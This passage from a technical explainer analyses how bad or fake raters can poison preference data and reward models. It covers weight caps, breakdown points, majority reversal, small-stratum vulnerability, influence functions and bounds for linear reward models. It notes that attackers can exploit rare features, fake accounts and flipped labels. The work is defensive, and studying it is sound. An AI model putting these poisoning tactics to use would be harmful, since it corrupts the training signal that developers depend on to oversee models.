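| Each comparison at most 3 times the average | 3% | 50% |
| Each rater at most 3 times the average | 0.3% | 50% |
| Stratum at most 10% of the total | 10% | 10% |

Weighting to a population target acts as a per-stratum cap, because it fixes each stratum's total weight at its target. The 200 accounts would take 9.1% of the total weight, leaving 0.9% for the 20 original members of S. A per-rater cap would have no effect here, since each member of the enlarged stratum would have a weight of only about 0.55. It is useful when a stratum has so few members that one of them holds most of its weight. If a developer applies both caps, the lower limit holds, although an attacker with accounts in several strata can add up the limits of those strata.

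### Multiples of the mean or median

The bound $kc/n$ comes from a cap stated as a multiple of the mean. Izrael and colleagues list 4 or 5 times the mean among the common caps, and say there are no strict rules for choosing one. Van de Kerckhove, Mohadjer and Krenzke reviewed six large surveys in *A Weight Trimming Approach to Achieve a Comparable Increase to Bias* and found that five trimmed their weights. The European Social Survey capped weights at 4 times the mean. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, typically capped them at 4 times the weight a student would have had if sampling had gone as planned.

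Extreme weights raise the mean, which loosens a cap based on it. Suppose 999 raters have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000. The mean is about 2, so a cap of 3 times the mean is about 6. After the developer applies the cap, the mean drops to about 1, so the capped rater still has nearly 6 times the average weight. The repeated procedure fixes this. A cap based on the median largely avoids the problem in a single pass, because the median stays at 1 however large the extreme weight is.

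NAEP uses the median. NCES's *Trimming of Student Weights for the 2017 Assessment* defines a trimming factor for student $k$ in trimming group $g$, which multiplies the student's weight:

$$t_{gk} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{M \times \text{median}_g}{w_{gk}} & \text{if } w_{gk} > M \times \text{median}_g \\[2ex] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $w_{gk}$ is the student's weight after adjustments for nonresponse, $\text{median}_g$ is the median of these weights in the group, and $M$ is a chosen multiple. With $M = 3.5$, a weight of 7 times the group's median gets a factor of 0.5, which reduces it to 3.5 times the median.

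This rule would still give a fixed bound if a developer used one median for the whole pool. At least half of the raters have weights at or above the median, so the median can't be more than twice the mean, before or after trimming. The bad raters' share of the weight would then be at most $2kM/n$. For three bad raters among 1,000 with $M$ = 3.5, the bound is 2.1%.

However, NAEP computes a separate median for each trimming group, which removes the protection against a heavily weighted group. If S were a trimming group, its median would be 5.0 and its threshold 17.5, so none of its members would lose any weight. Survey designers have a good reason to use groups. As Van de Kerckhove and colleagues explain, some weights are large because of the sample design, and designers do not want to treat them as errors. But a large weight gives a bad rater the same influence whether it results from the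 design or from an accident.

NCES also raises the threshold when it would trim the weights of too many students. In 2022, for example, it raised the threshold from 3.5 to 4.5 for the private school samples in mathematics and reading. That year it trimmed the weights of 35 of about 483,700 students, compared with 149 of about 826,000 in 2017. The OECD's survey of adult skills uses a threshold of $3.5\sqrt{1+CV^2}$ times the median weight, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, so the threshold rises as the weights vary more. Even so, the survey's organisers did not apply the rule in three of the 15 countries they weighted, because the weights varied so much that it would have trimmed a high percentage of them.

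These choices make sense for surveys, which trim mainly to reduce random error. In the 11 countries that Van de Kerckhove and colleagues examined, trimming changed average numeracy scores of around 250 by less than 0.1 under each of three rules. But a threshold that rises with the weights protects poorly against bad raters, because it is weakest when a few raters have the most influence. A developer should fix $c$ in advance and accept that some strata will miss their targets.

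### Why a percentile gives no fixed bound

Pew trims weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles, so its cap depends on which raters are in the sample. In the running example, members of S have the top 2% of weights, so the 99th percentile is 5.0 and a cap there changes nothing. A cap at the 95th percentile would be 0.918, which would give everyone the same weight and undo the demographic correction.

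An attacker may be able to exploit a jump like this. Suppose S has only 9 members in a pool of 1,000. Each member would have a weight of 11.1 before trimming. Because S makes up less than 1% of the pool, the 99th percentile is the weight of an ordinary rater, and a cap there leaves S with 0.9% of the total weight. If three fake accounts join S, its 12 members make up 1.2% of the pool. The 99th percentile jumps to the weight of S's members, now about 8.4, so the cap no longer lowers it. The three accounts get 2.5% of the total weight, whereas a cap of 3 times the mean would have held them to 0.9%.

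Rules based on the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, also depend on which raters are in the pool. Izrael and colleagues mention a threshold of the median plus 5 or 6 times this range. In the running example, more than three quarters of the raters have the same weight, so the range is zero and the threshold equals the median, 0.918, which again undoes the correction. If the weights were widely spread, the threshold would be high.

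### The cap built into sortition weights

The Soft Panel has a cap even if the developer never adds one, because no inclusion probability can exceed 1. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, note that the probabilities have the same sum for every lottery over panels of a given size, so the limit on one rater's weight share does not depend on using LEXIMIN. For a panel of 145, it is

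$$\frac{\pi_i}{\sum_j \pi_j} \le \frac{1}{145} \approx 0.69\%$$

If a rater's weight can reach about 9.6 times the average, three bad raters out of 1,394 could hold up to 2.1% of the total weight. With a cap of 3 times the average, they could hold at most 0.65%.

Raters can reach this limit. Sana and colleagues let each category's share of the panel differ from its target by up to a tenth of that target, so a category with a 5% target needs at least 7 of the 145 seats. If the pool had only 7 people in that category, each would be on every possible panel and have an inclusion probability of 1. Sana and colleagues report that 145 is the largest panel that can meet their quotas, which suggests that the panel used nearly all the available raters in some groups. They give the sum of the inclusion probabilities but not the largest one, so it isn't clear how many raters come near the limit.

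Because the probabilities sum to 145 from the start, this cap needs no rescaling and has no leakage. But hiring more raters does not lower the cap. With 14,000 raters and the same panel size, one person could still hold 0.69% of the weight, about 97 times the average. Only a larger panel would lower the cap, and that would require more raters from the scarce groups.

A developer who wants a tighter limit can clip the inclusion probabilities. In the Soft Panel data, a cap of 3 times the average is a probability of 0.31. If clipping reduced the sum of the probabilities by a tenth, dividing by the new sum would put each capped rater at 3.3 times the average, so the developer needs the repeated procedure here too.

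## How many bad raters it takes to break the result

The limit $kc/n$ describes how far $k$ bad raters can shift an average. A developer may also want to know how many bad raters it would take to make the result worthless, or to reverse it. Statisticians answer the first question with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. A weight cap raises the number of bad raters needed in some cases, but not for an average of unbounded scores, and usually not for the small stratum's own result.

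### The breakdown point

Hampel first worked out the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). He was approximating the effect of small amounts of bad data with a straight line, and he wanted to know roughly how much bad data the approximation could take. The simplest answer was the amount at which the error becomes infinite. *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Hampel, 2005) gives the rule of thumb that the straight line is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

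Hampel's definition describes what happens in the limit of very large samples. David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite samples in 1983, which Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, write as

$$\text{breakdown point} = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{y} \big|T(x) - T(y)\big| = \infty\Big\}$$

Here $x$ is the original sample of $n$ values, $y$ is any sample made by changing at most $k$ of them, and $T$ is the estimate. The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, because changing one value can move it any distance, and the median has one of about 1/2. No estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data can have a breakdown point above about 1/2. If someone shifts half of the values by the same huge distance, the data form two identical clusters, and there is no way to tell from the data which one is the original.

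This definition counts data points, which is misleading when some carry more weight than others. Training a model across many machines raises the same problem. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) gives unequal weights to updates from different phones and measures corruption by the corrupted phones' share of the total weight. *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025) does the same for machines that work at different speeds, since faster machines send more updates and so have more influence.

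For raters, the weighted breakdown point is therefore a critical weight share, which the developer can convert into a number of people. Sort the weights from largest to smallest as $w_{(1)} \ge w_{(2)} \ge \dots$, scaled to average 1, and let $\tau$ be the critical share. The fewest raters who can break the result is

$$k^* = \min\big\{k : w_{(1)} + \dots + w_{(k)} \ge \tau n\big\} \;\ge\; \frac{\tau n}{c}$$

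The inequality holds because no rater contributes more than $c$ to the sum.

Weight share alone isn't always enough to measure corruption. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) describes a method that needs both the fraction of bad participants and their share of the data to be small, so it measures corruption by the larger of the two. If an attacker adds 200 fake accounts to S, the 20-member stratum with a 10% target, those accounts hold only 9% of the weight but make up 17% of the pool, so corruption by this measure is 17%.

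### Weighted means and medians

A cap on weights cannot raise the breakdown point of a weighted mean if the scores have no limit. A rater can offset a lower weight with a larger score, so one rater can still move the mean arbitrarily far. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, makes the same point for large samples by mixing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of arbitrary data into a clean distribution. The mean can then be arbitrarily wrong for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, so its breakdown point in the limit is zero.

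A weighted median does have a useful breakdown point. The weighted median is the score at which the raters' weights, added up from the lowest score, first pass half of the total. (If the sum hits exactly half, the usual convention averages that score and the next one.) Bad raters need half of the total weight to push the median arbitrarily far, so $\tau = 1/2$ and at least $n/(2c)$ raters must take part.

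In the running example, the largest weight is 5, so breaking the weighted median takes at least 100 bad raters. A cap of 3 raises this lower bound to 167. The exact minimum is much higher, and the cap raises it much less, from 456 to 479. Without the cap, an attacker who corrupts all 20 members of S controls 100 of the 500 units of weight needed, and the other 400 require 436 raters with a weight of 0.918 each. With the cap, S supplies 60 units, and the other 440 require 459 raters with a weight of 0.959 each.

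The guarantee is so far below the exact number because it allows for a pool in which 100 raters have a weight of 5, and here only 20 do. Such a pool would arise if people over 50 were supposed to have half of the weight but made up only 100 of the 1,000 raters. Each of them would then have a weight of 5, and corrupting those 100 would break the median. A cap of 3 would raise the number of corrupted raters needed from 100 to 358. So a cap protects the weighted median substantially when the high-weight raters together hold a large part of the total weight, but hardly helps when they are a few people in one small stratum.

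Below the breakdown point, the error is bounded but can still be large. If bad raters with weight share $a$ all give very high scores, the weighted median moves from the 50th percentile of the honest scores to percentile $50/(1-a)$. The three bad raters in S, with 1.5% of the weight, move it to about the 51st percentile. Bad raters with 40% of the weight would move it to the 83rd, and those with 49% to the 98th. Dahan and Levy's guarantee for weighted medians also weakens as the bad share approaches half. It assumes that honest inputs are independent and have limited variance, and its error factor is $\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the bad weight share. The factor is 1.3 at a share of 10%, 9 at 40%, and 650 at 49%.

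### Reversing a majority

With binary labels, a few bad raters can change which response wins. The usual definition of breakdown misses this because a weighted share of votes always lies between 0% and 100%, so nobody can push it to infinity. Davies and Gather note that an estimate can have a breakdown point of 1 when its possible range is known in advance. Hampel thought that different needs require different definitions of breakdown, and for preference labels the natural one is the reversal of a majority.

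Suppose response A has a weighted share of $0.5 + m$. If bad raters with weight share $a$ would honestly have chosen A but switch to B, A's share falls by $a$, so they can reverse any comparison in which $m < a$. The three bad raters in S could overturn a result of 51.2% to 48.8% without a cap, but a cap of 3 prevents this by reducing their share of the weight to 0.9%. Bad raters who join the pool instead of switching sides can overturn a lead only about half as large.

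The critical share is now $m$, and an attacker needs at least $mn/c$ raters to reach it. The table compares this lower bound with the exact number needed in the running example. The table assumes that the honest split is the same with and without the cap, and that every rater the attacker corrupts had favoured the winner.

| Result | Critical share | No cap: exact | No cap: guaranteed | Cap of 3: exact | Cap of 3: guaranteed |
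| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% to 49% | 1% | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 55% to 45% | 5% | 10 | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| 60% to 40% | 10% | 20 | 20 | 62 | 34 |
| Weighted median | 50% | 456 | 100 | 479 | 167 |

The first three rows give the number of raters needed for a tie, so an attacker may need one more to win outright. The guarantee is exact for close comparisons because S alone has enough weight to decide them. The cap also makes the largest proportional difference in these cases. It triples the number of raters needed to overturn a 60–40 result but adds only 5% to the number needed to break the median.

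How much a few bad raters matter depends on how many comparisons are close. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmfulness, which suggests that many comparisons are close.

These numbers also assume that all 1,000 raters judge the same comparison, which rarely happens. If 20 raters judge it and one of them belongs to S, that rater holds 22% of the weight on the comparison without a cap and 14% with a cap of 3. With or without the cap, one bad rater could then reverse a 60% to 40% result. In PRISM, participants held their own conversations, so a single person usually supplies the label and there is no majority to reverse. A cap defined over the whole pool limits a rater's influence on totals, such as how often one model beats another across all conversations, but not on a particular comparison.

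### Breakdown inside the stratum

Ten of the 20 raters in S can control the stratum's apparent preference, because they hold half of its weight whatever the cap. The three bad raters hold 15% of that weight, which is enough to reverse any verdict within S that is closer than 65% to 35%. A per-rater cap helps inside a stratum only when its members have unequal weights, as in the Daybreak poll, where one young man held nearly 8% of the weight of all Black respondents.

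This matters even if the developer never reports results by group. Suppose all 20 members of S honestly prefer A. They add 10 percentage points to A's share without a cap and 6 with a cap of 3. If ten of them, or 1% of the pool, switch to B, S contributes equally to both sides and no longer affects which one wins, whatever the cap.

An attacker using fake accounts would need to add 20 to match the 20 honest members, or 200 in a stratum with 200 honest members.

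### Corruption divided by group size

Small groups remain vulnerable even with more sophisticated training. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* that an attacker can sometimes force any training method to treat two groups unequally, and that the inequality grows as the smaller group shrinks.

They study classifiers, models that answer yes or no, for instance on whether an applicant should get a job. One of their measures of unfairness is the gap between the two groups' rates of "yes" answers. In their model of an attack, each data point falls under the attacker's control with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. The attacker can replace everything about these points, including the label and the recorded group, and knows the training method, the true distribution and all the clean data. If $P_0$ is the smaller group's share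 of the population, then in the worst case, with probability at least one half, the trained classifier is as accurate as any available but has excess unfairness of at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\; 1\right\}$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.3% and two equally large groups, the gap is 0.3 percentage points. If the smaller group makes up 2% of the data, the gap is 7.5 points. Because accuracy doesn't suffer, a developer who checks only overall accuracy would not notice. A related theorem gives a similar gap and an accuracy loss of about $\alpha$. Konstantinov and Lampert also prove comparable bounds for equal opportunity, which compares the groups' rates of "yes" only among people who deserve one.

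The proofs construct two populations that differ only in some rare cases. In each population, the attacker inserts the rare cases of the other one until the corrupted datasets have the same distribution. The fairer classifier differs between the two populations, but it is impossible to tell from the data which population they came from, so any training method picks a poor classifier for at least one of them. Collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help. Konstantinov and Lampert also describe methods whose error stays within a constant factor of these limits when there is enough data, so the limits don't greatly overstate how the harm grows.

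The theorem is a worst-case result showing that some sets of candidate classifiers are vulnerable. It can't hold for every set, because a classifier that always outputs "yes" is perfectly fair whatever the attacker does. It also assumes two groups, unweighted data and yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't directly cover a reward model trained on weighted preferences.

If all the bad data is labeled as coming from the small group, the ratio in the formula, the corruption rate divided by the group's share, is the contamination rate inside the group. For S this is 0.3% / 2% = 15% with equal weights, 1.5% / 10% = 15% with demographic weights, and 0.9% / 6% = 15% under a cap of 3. The ratio stays the same because reweighting and capping scale the numerator and denominator by the same factor. To lower it, the developer has to recruit more honest members of the group or remove bad ones.

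### Keeping the damage inside one group

A training method can at least prevent bad labels in one group from harming another, but Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) show in *Multigroup Robustness* that ordinary training may not do this. In their example, a model must give everyone the same answer, 0 or 1, and the training labels are split evenly between the two. Training selects the majority label, so a few flipped labels in any group can change the answer for the entire population.

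Their alternative guarantees that a group's average prediction changes only as much as the data from that group change. Let $p$ be the model trained on $n$ clean data points and $p'$ the model trained on corrupted data. For every group $C$ on a list chosen in advance,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-p'(x))\,\mathbf{1}(x \in C)\big]\Big| \;\le\; \frac{F_C + A_C}{n} + \varepsilon$$

where $F_C$ is the net change in the number of 1-labels in the group, $A_C$ is the number of points that the attacker added to it or removed from it, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The left side averages over the whole population, so the change within the group is this figure divided by the group's share. If three of 1,000 labels change, all in a group that makes up 2% of the population, the group's average prediction may move by 15 percentage points plus the tolerance. The guarantee thus protects everyone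 else from S's bad raters, and S from everyone else's, but it leaves S exposed to its own.

Hu and colleagues train a model in the ordinary way and then correct it. They look for a group whose average prediction differs too much from its average label, shift all predictions for that group by a small step, and repeat until no such group remains. In tests on US census data, they trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and corrupted the labels of white men. Ordinary models' predictions became biased for white women and for Black men and women, whose data were untouched. The corrected models' average predictions stayed close to the correct averages, and their accuracy was similar to that of the ordinary models. They also withstood an attack that targeted white women by adding only mislabelled data about white men.

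The proof requires the clean inputs to be independent draws from one population, although the labels can be anything. It also requires a lot of data, and the amount grows with the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$. With ten groups and 57,750 data points, the size of the Soft Panel dataset, the proof's upper bound on the left side of the formula is at least 0.28, even if none of the group's data has been tampered with. For a group with a 10% share, the left side can never exceed 0.10 anyway, so the proof gives no useful guarantee at this size, and support for the method there comes from the experiments.

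Applying the method to raters would also require changing the model, because the groups must be identifiable from the model's input and a standard reward model receives no information about the rater, only a prompt and a response. A developer would have to train a model that predicts how a person with given attributes would label each pair. Even then, the guarantee would not protect against a fake account that claims to belong to S, because the account would count as a change to S's own data.

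## From the weighted average to the reward model

Bad raters can move a weighted average by at most their share of the weight. Their effect on a reward model also depends on which responses they compared and how many other raters compared similar ones, and a weight cap limits neither. If training penalises large parameters, there is still a provable limit on how far bad raters can move the rewards of a simple reward model with fixed features. The proof does not extend to the large networks that developers usually train.

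### The influence function

Let $s_j$ be the weight share of comparison $j$, so that the shares of all comparisons sum to 1. In the Soft Panel formula, this is the rater's weight share divided by the number of comparisons the rater made. Training minimises

$$F(\theta) = \sum_j s_j\,\ell_j(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

The last term is an L2 penalty with strength $\lambda$, which discourages large parameters. At the minimum, the gradient of $F$ is zero. Suppose the developer adds a small extra share $\varepsilon$ to comparison $j$, whose loss has gradient $g_j$. The minimum moves to a point where the gradient of $F$ plus $\varepsilon g_j$ is zero. For a small move $\Delta\theta$, the gradient of $F$ changes by about $H\Delta\theta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ and measures how sharply $F$ curves in each direction. Setting $H\Delta\theta +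 \varepsilon g_j = 0$ gives $\Delta\theta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_j$.

The influence function is $-H^{-1}g_j$, the shift in the parameters per unit of added share. It is the straight-line approximation that Hampel was studying when he came to the breakdown point. Adding a comparison with share $s_j$ therefore shifts the parameters by about

$$\Delta\theta \approx -H^{-1}\, s_j\, g_j$$

The cap limits only $s_j$. The gradient depends on the two responses and on how unlikely the label is under the model. In a linear reward model, the reward is $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of numbers (features) describing the prompt and response. Let $z$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient is $-(1-p)\,z$. Ignoring the sign, a label with 95% probability under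 the model contributes $0.05z$, while one with 5% probability contributes $0.95z$.

Flipping a label has a simpler effect. The flipped label has gradient $p\,z$, so the change is

$$p\,z - \big(-(1-p)\,z\big) = z$$

Flipping a label changes the comparison's unweighted gradient by exactly the feature difference, whatever the model currently predicts. A poisoner therefore gains as much from flipping an obvious comparison as from flipping a close one with the same feature difference and weight. Removing a label, by contrast, only takes away its existing gradient, which is small if the model already gave that label a high probability.

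### Comparisons that few others resemble

The inverse Hessian is large in directions where the objective is nearly flat, which happens when few comparisons involve responses that differ in a feature. Suppose 1,000 raters, each with weight 1, make one comparison each. In 990, the responses differ only in a common feature, such as how formal they are. In the other 10, they differ only in a rare one, such as whether they follow the tenancy law of a small country. Every feature difference has length 1, raters are evenly split within each group of comparisons, and $\lambda$ is 0.001.

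| | Curvature from the data | Shift in the reward gap from one flipped label | New predicted preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common feature | 0.2475 | 0.004 | 50.1% |
| Rare feature | 0.0025 | 0.29 | 57.1% |

Each comparison adds its share times $p(1-p)$ to the curvature, so the curvature from the data is 99 times as large along the common feature. With the penalty included, flipping a label on the rare feature has about 71 times the effect of flipping one on the common feature. Both raters have an ordinary weight, so even a cap of 1 would not change this.

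An attacker who writes the prompts can choose a topic that hardly anyone else asks about. A developer can look for comparisons on such topics by calculating $z \cdot H^{-1}z$, which measures how far flipping a pair's label would move that pair's reward gap, per unit of weight share. The developer could then buy extra labels for the pairs with the highest values, so that each pair depends less on one person.

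### A bound for a linear reward model

The influence function is accurate only for small changes. For flipped labels in a linear reward model, an exact bound holds for any number of bad raters. It assumes that no feature difference is longer than $B$, which the developer can ensure by scaling the features.

Writing $u = \theta \cdot z$ for the reward gap, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-u})$ for the original label and $\log(1+e^{u})$ for the flipped one. The second minus the first is exactly $u$. If bad raters flip labels with total weight share $a$, they therefore change the objective from $F(\theta)$ to

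$$F'(\theta) = F(\theta) + \theta \cdot v, \qquad v = \sum_{j\ \text{flipped}} s_j z_j$$

The length of $v$ is at most $aB$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the minimum of $F$ and $\hat\theta'$ the minimum of $F'$, and let $\Delta = \hat\theta' - \hat\theta$. The gradient of $F$ is zero at $\hat\theta$ and $-v$ at $\hat\theta'$. The Bradley–Terry loss of a linear model never curves downwards, and the penalty adds curvature $\lambda$ in every direction, so

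$$\lambda\|\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; \big(\nabla F(\hat\theta') - \nabla F(\hat\theta)\big)\cdot\Delta \;=\; -v\cdot\Delta \;\le\; aB\,\|\Delta\|$$

Dividing by $\lambda\|\Delta\|$ gives the bound:

$$\|\hat\theta' - \hat\theta\| \;\le\; \frac{aB}{\lambda}$$

The reward gap between any two responses whose features differ by at most $B$ can then shift by at most $aB^2/\lambda$. A per-rater cap keeps $a$ below $kc/n$, so it also limits this shift. In the running example, the cap of 3 lowers $a$ from 1.5% to 0.9%, which reduces the bound by two fifths. The table shows how far an evenly balanced comparison could move when $B = 1$.

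| Penalty $\lambda$ | Largest shift, no cap | Largest shift, cap of 3 | Prediction when all raters agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.15 (50% to 54%) | 0.09 (50% to 52%) | 84% |
| 0.01 | 1.5 (50% to 82%) | 0.9 (50% to 71%) | 97% |
| 0.001 | 15 (50% to nearly 100%) | 9 (50% to nearly 100%) | 99.5% |

The last column shows how much a strong penalty lowers the model's predicted probability that the preferred response wins, when all raters agree and every comparison has the same feature difference, of length 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that probability would be only 84%. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the model would reflect the agreement well, but the bound would be too loose to be useful, with or without the cap.

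Bad raters can come close to the bound if nobody else's comparisons involve the feature they are attacking. If only the three bad raters in S compare responses that differ in some feature, flipping all their labels moves the reward gap by 1.1 when $\lambda$ is 0.01, compared with a bound of 1.5. If all 1,000 raters' comparisons involve the feature and opinion is evenly split, the same three would move the gap by only about 0.06.

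An attacker who writes prompts can change $z$ as well as the label. Replacing a comparison swaps one gradient of length at most $B$ for another, so the change can be up to $2B$ and the bound doubles to $2aB/\lambda$. The developer should also check whether the training code averages the losses or adds them. If it adds them and keeps the penalty coefficient fixed, the effective $\lambda$ shrinks as the pool grows. Hiring more raters then lowers the bad raters' weight share but weakens the penalty by the same factor, so the bound does not change.

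### Equal shifts in preference, unequal shifts in reward

Even when every rater judges the same pair, the same shift in support can change the reward by very different amounts. Without a penalty, the Bradley–Terry model fits a weighted share of $p$ with a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slope is $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, which is 4 at 50% agreement and 51 at 98%. The table shows how much the gap falls when bad raters vote against the majority but would have agreed with it if they had voted honestly.

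| Honest agreement | Honest reward gap | Fall with no cap (1.5 points) | Fall with a cap of 3 (0.9 points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

So the same three raters move the reward gap almost ten times as far at 98% agreement as at 50%. If all raters agreed when answering honestly, the fitted gap would be infinite, and the three could reduce it to 4.2.

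This makes no difference when a developer only uses the reward model to choose between those two responses, because the better one still wins easily. It can matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward is part of the training signal. It also affects comparisons that no rater made. A reward model scores each response separately, so the score gap between A and B equals the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B. Suppose A and B each beat C with 98% support, and nobody has compared A with B. The model gives A and B equal scores. If the three bad raters then vote against A in its comparison with C, A's predicted chance of beating B falls from 50% to 36%, or to 41% with a cap of 3.

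Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study this effect in general and prove that, in any model where preferences depend smoothly on score differences, one predicted preference can be arbitrarily sensitive to another that is close to 0% or 100%. In their example, option A beats option C 99% of the time in the data, and C beats option B 2% of the time. Two trained models both reproduce the 2% exactly, but the first learns 99.99% instead of 99%, and the second learns 98.01%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first model gives A a 99.5% chance of beating B (the paper says about 96%), and the second gives it about 50%.

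Xu and Kankanhalli also tested a language model, since a model trained on preferences need not follow the formula. They used direct preference optimization to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial data about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of the comparisons, how often the second beat a third varied between datasets, and no data compared the first with the third. The trained models' preferences between animals swung from nearly 0% to nearly 100% after comparatively small changes in the data. However, some of the large swings happened where the theory did not predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest this may be due to the model's existing biases or to difficulties in optimization. The experiment therefore shows that such jumps happen in language models, but not that the formula predicts where they happen.

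They conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken the strongest preferences. An L2 penalty weakens them, as in the earlier table, where it turned unanimous agreement into a 97% prediction. They also prove that the sensitive region is smaller when a model is trained on rankings of three or more responses, which gives developers another option. Rankings usually cost more to collect, but PRISM's raters already scored several responses at once, so a developer could use their scores as rankings instead of splitting them into pairs.

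### Two votes out of 57,477

Language model leaderboards provide a real test of the influence function. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model, which amounts to a linear reward model whose only features record which language model wrote each response. Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025).

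Because trying every subset would take far too long, the method computes each vote's influence on the gap between two models, adds up the influences of the votes that most favour the leader, and drops those votes. It then refits the scores from scratch to check that the order really changes. It starts with the pairs of models that have the smallest gaps, and a search through about 50,000 votes takes under three minutes on a laptop.

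In a historical dataset of 57,477 votes, dropping two (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both GPT-4 previews. In each of these votes, one of the previews had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The prompts were about making Python classes that others could install and choosing C++ projects that would look good on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the responses to GPT-5.1, it preferred the GPT-4 response both times. Both votes are the kind of upset that has a large gradient, though this doesn't prove that the voters were careless.

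Apart from an adjustment for ties, every vote had the same weight, so a weight cap would not have helped. The top two models were so close that a tiny change in their scores reversed their order. After Huang and colleagues removed all the second-placed model's games, changing the leader took 38 dropped votes. It took 63 when they also removed the games of the models ranked third to fifth. MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with answers judged mostly by graduate students, was far more stable. Changing its leader took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

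Dropping data at random did much less harm. Dropping a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials, and doing the same on the other leaderboards never changed the leader. Confidence intervals help only partly. Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their intervals overlap, and dropping 29 votes changed which models shared first place. Huang and colleagues point out that these intervals measure how much the scores would vary between random samples, not the effect of removing the few votes that most affect the ranking.

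They chose the votes to drop after seeing all the data, so two bad raters could not count on having the same effect. An attacker who watched a public leaderboard could see that the top two were close, but would still have to get the right votes into the data. The method can also miss fragile rankings. Several votes may have little influence individually but a large effect together, so failing to find a small set that changes the ranking does not prove that none exists. The method is most useful to a developer for checking a particular decision, such as which of two reward models to use. The developer can run it with capped weights to see whether the cap changes the answer.

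### Attackers who adapt during training

The bound $aB/\lambda$ applies when training reaches the minimum on a fixed dataset. But many developers keep updating their models as new feedback arrives, and an attacker can watch the model change and choose the next bad label accordingly. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate certificates, which are proven upper limits on the damage any such attacker can do.

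Bose and colleagues' model trains on one data point at a time, taking one step on each. Each point is bad with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, and the attacker, who knows the model's current parameters, can choose any bad point whose features have length at most 1. For classification and reward learning, they use a linear model with an L2 penalty and the hinge loss, which is zero once the model is right by a sufficient margin. Each step multiplies the parameters by $1-\lambda\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then adds at most $\eta$ to their length. If the parameters start with length at most $1/\lambda$, they therefore stay within that limit whatever the attacker does. Within this limit, a convex optimisation problem gives an upper bound on the attacker's long-run average success.

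They tried this on reward learning with HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that raters scored for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each prompt and response into features, then reduced these to 30 dimensions. In both the certificates and the simulated attacks, some choices of step size and penalty left the reward model much more vulnerable than others. In related image experiments, where they assumed that 1% to 5% of the data was bad, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified limit.

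Their $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a weight share if the developer draws raters at random in proportion to their weights. The three bad raters in S would then supply 1.5% of the training points, or 0.9% with a cap of 3. Both figures are close to the range tested. However, the certificates do not apply directly, because HelpSteer contains scores for single responses rather than pairwise choices, and the hinge loss is not the Bradley–Terry loss. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

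### Why the proof needs fixed features

When a developer fine-tunes the whole network, the features change during training. Flipping a label still adds the reward gap $u(\theta)$ to its loss, but the gap is no longer a linear function of the parameters. The flip now changes the gradient by $\nabla_\theta u(\theta)$, and no fixed $B$ limits the length of that vector.

The larger problem is that the objective is no longer convex, so it can curve downwards in some directions and have many separate minima. The proof used the fact that moving away from the minimum always increases the gradient in the direction of the move. Without that property, a few flipped labels might lead training to a different minimum far from the first, however small their weight share. The influence function also becomes less reliable, because it describes how one minimum moves and assumes that training has reached it.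 The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a fine-tuned network, though this doesn't show that such a network is more fragile in practice.

Developers can restore the guarantee by freezing the network and training only the final linear layer, with a penalty and with features scaled to a limited length. The frozen network must not have been trained on the bad raters' labels. The reward model may be less accurate, because it can only use distinctions that the frozen network already represents.

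### When weights lose their effect

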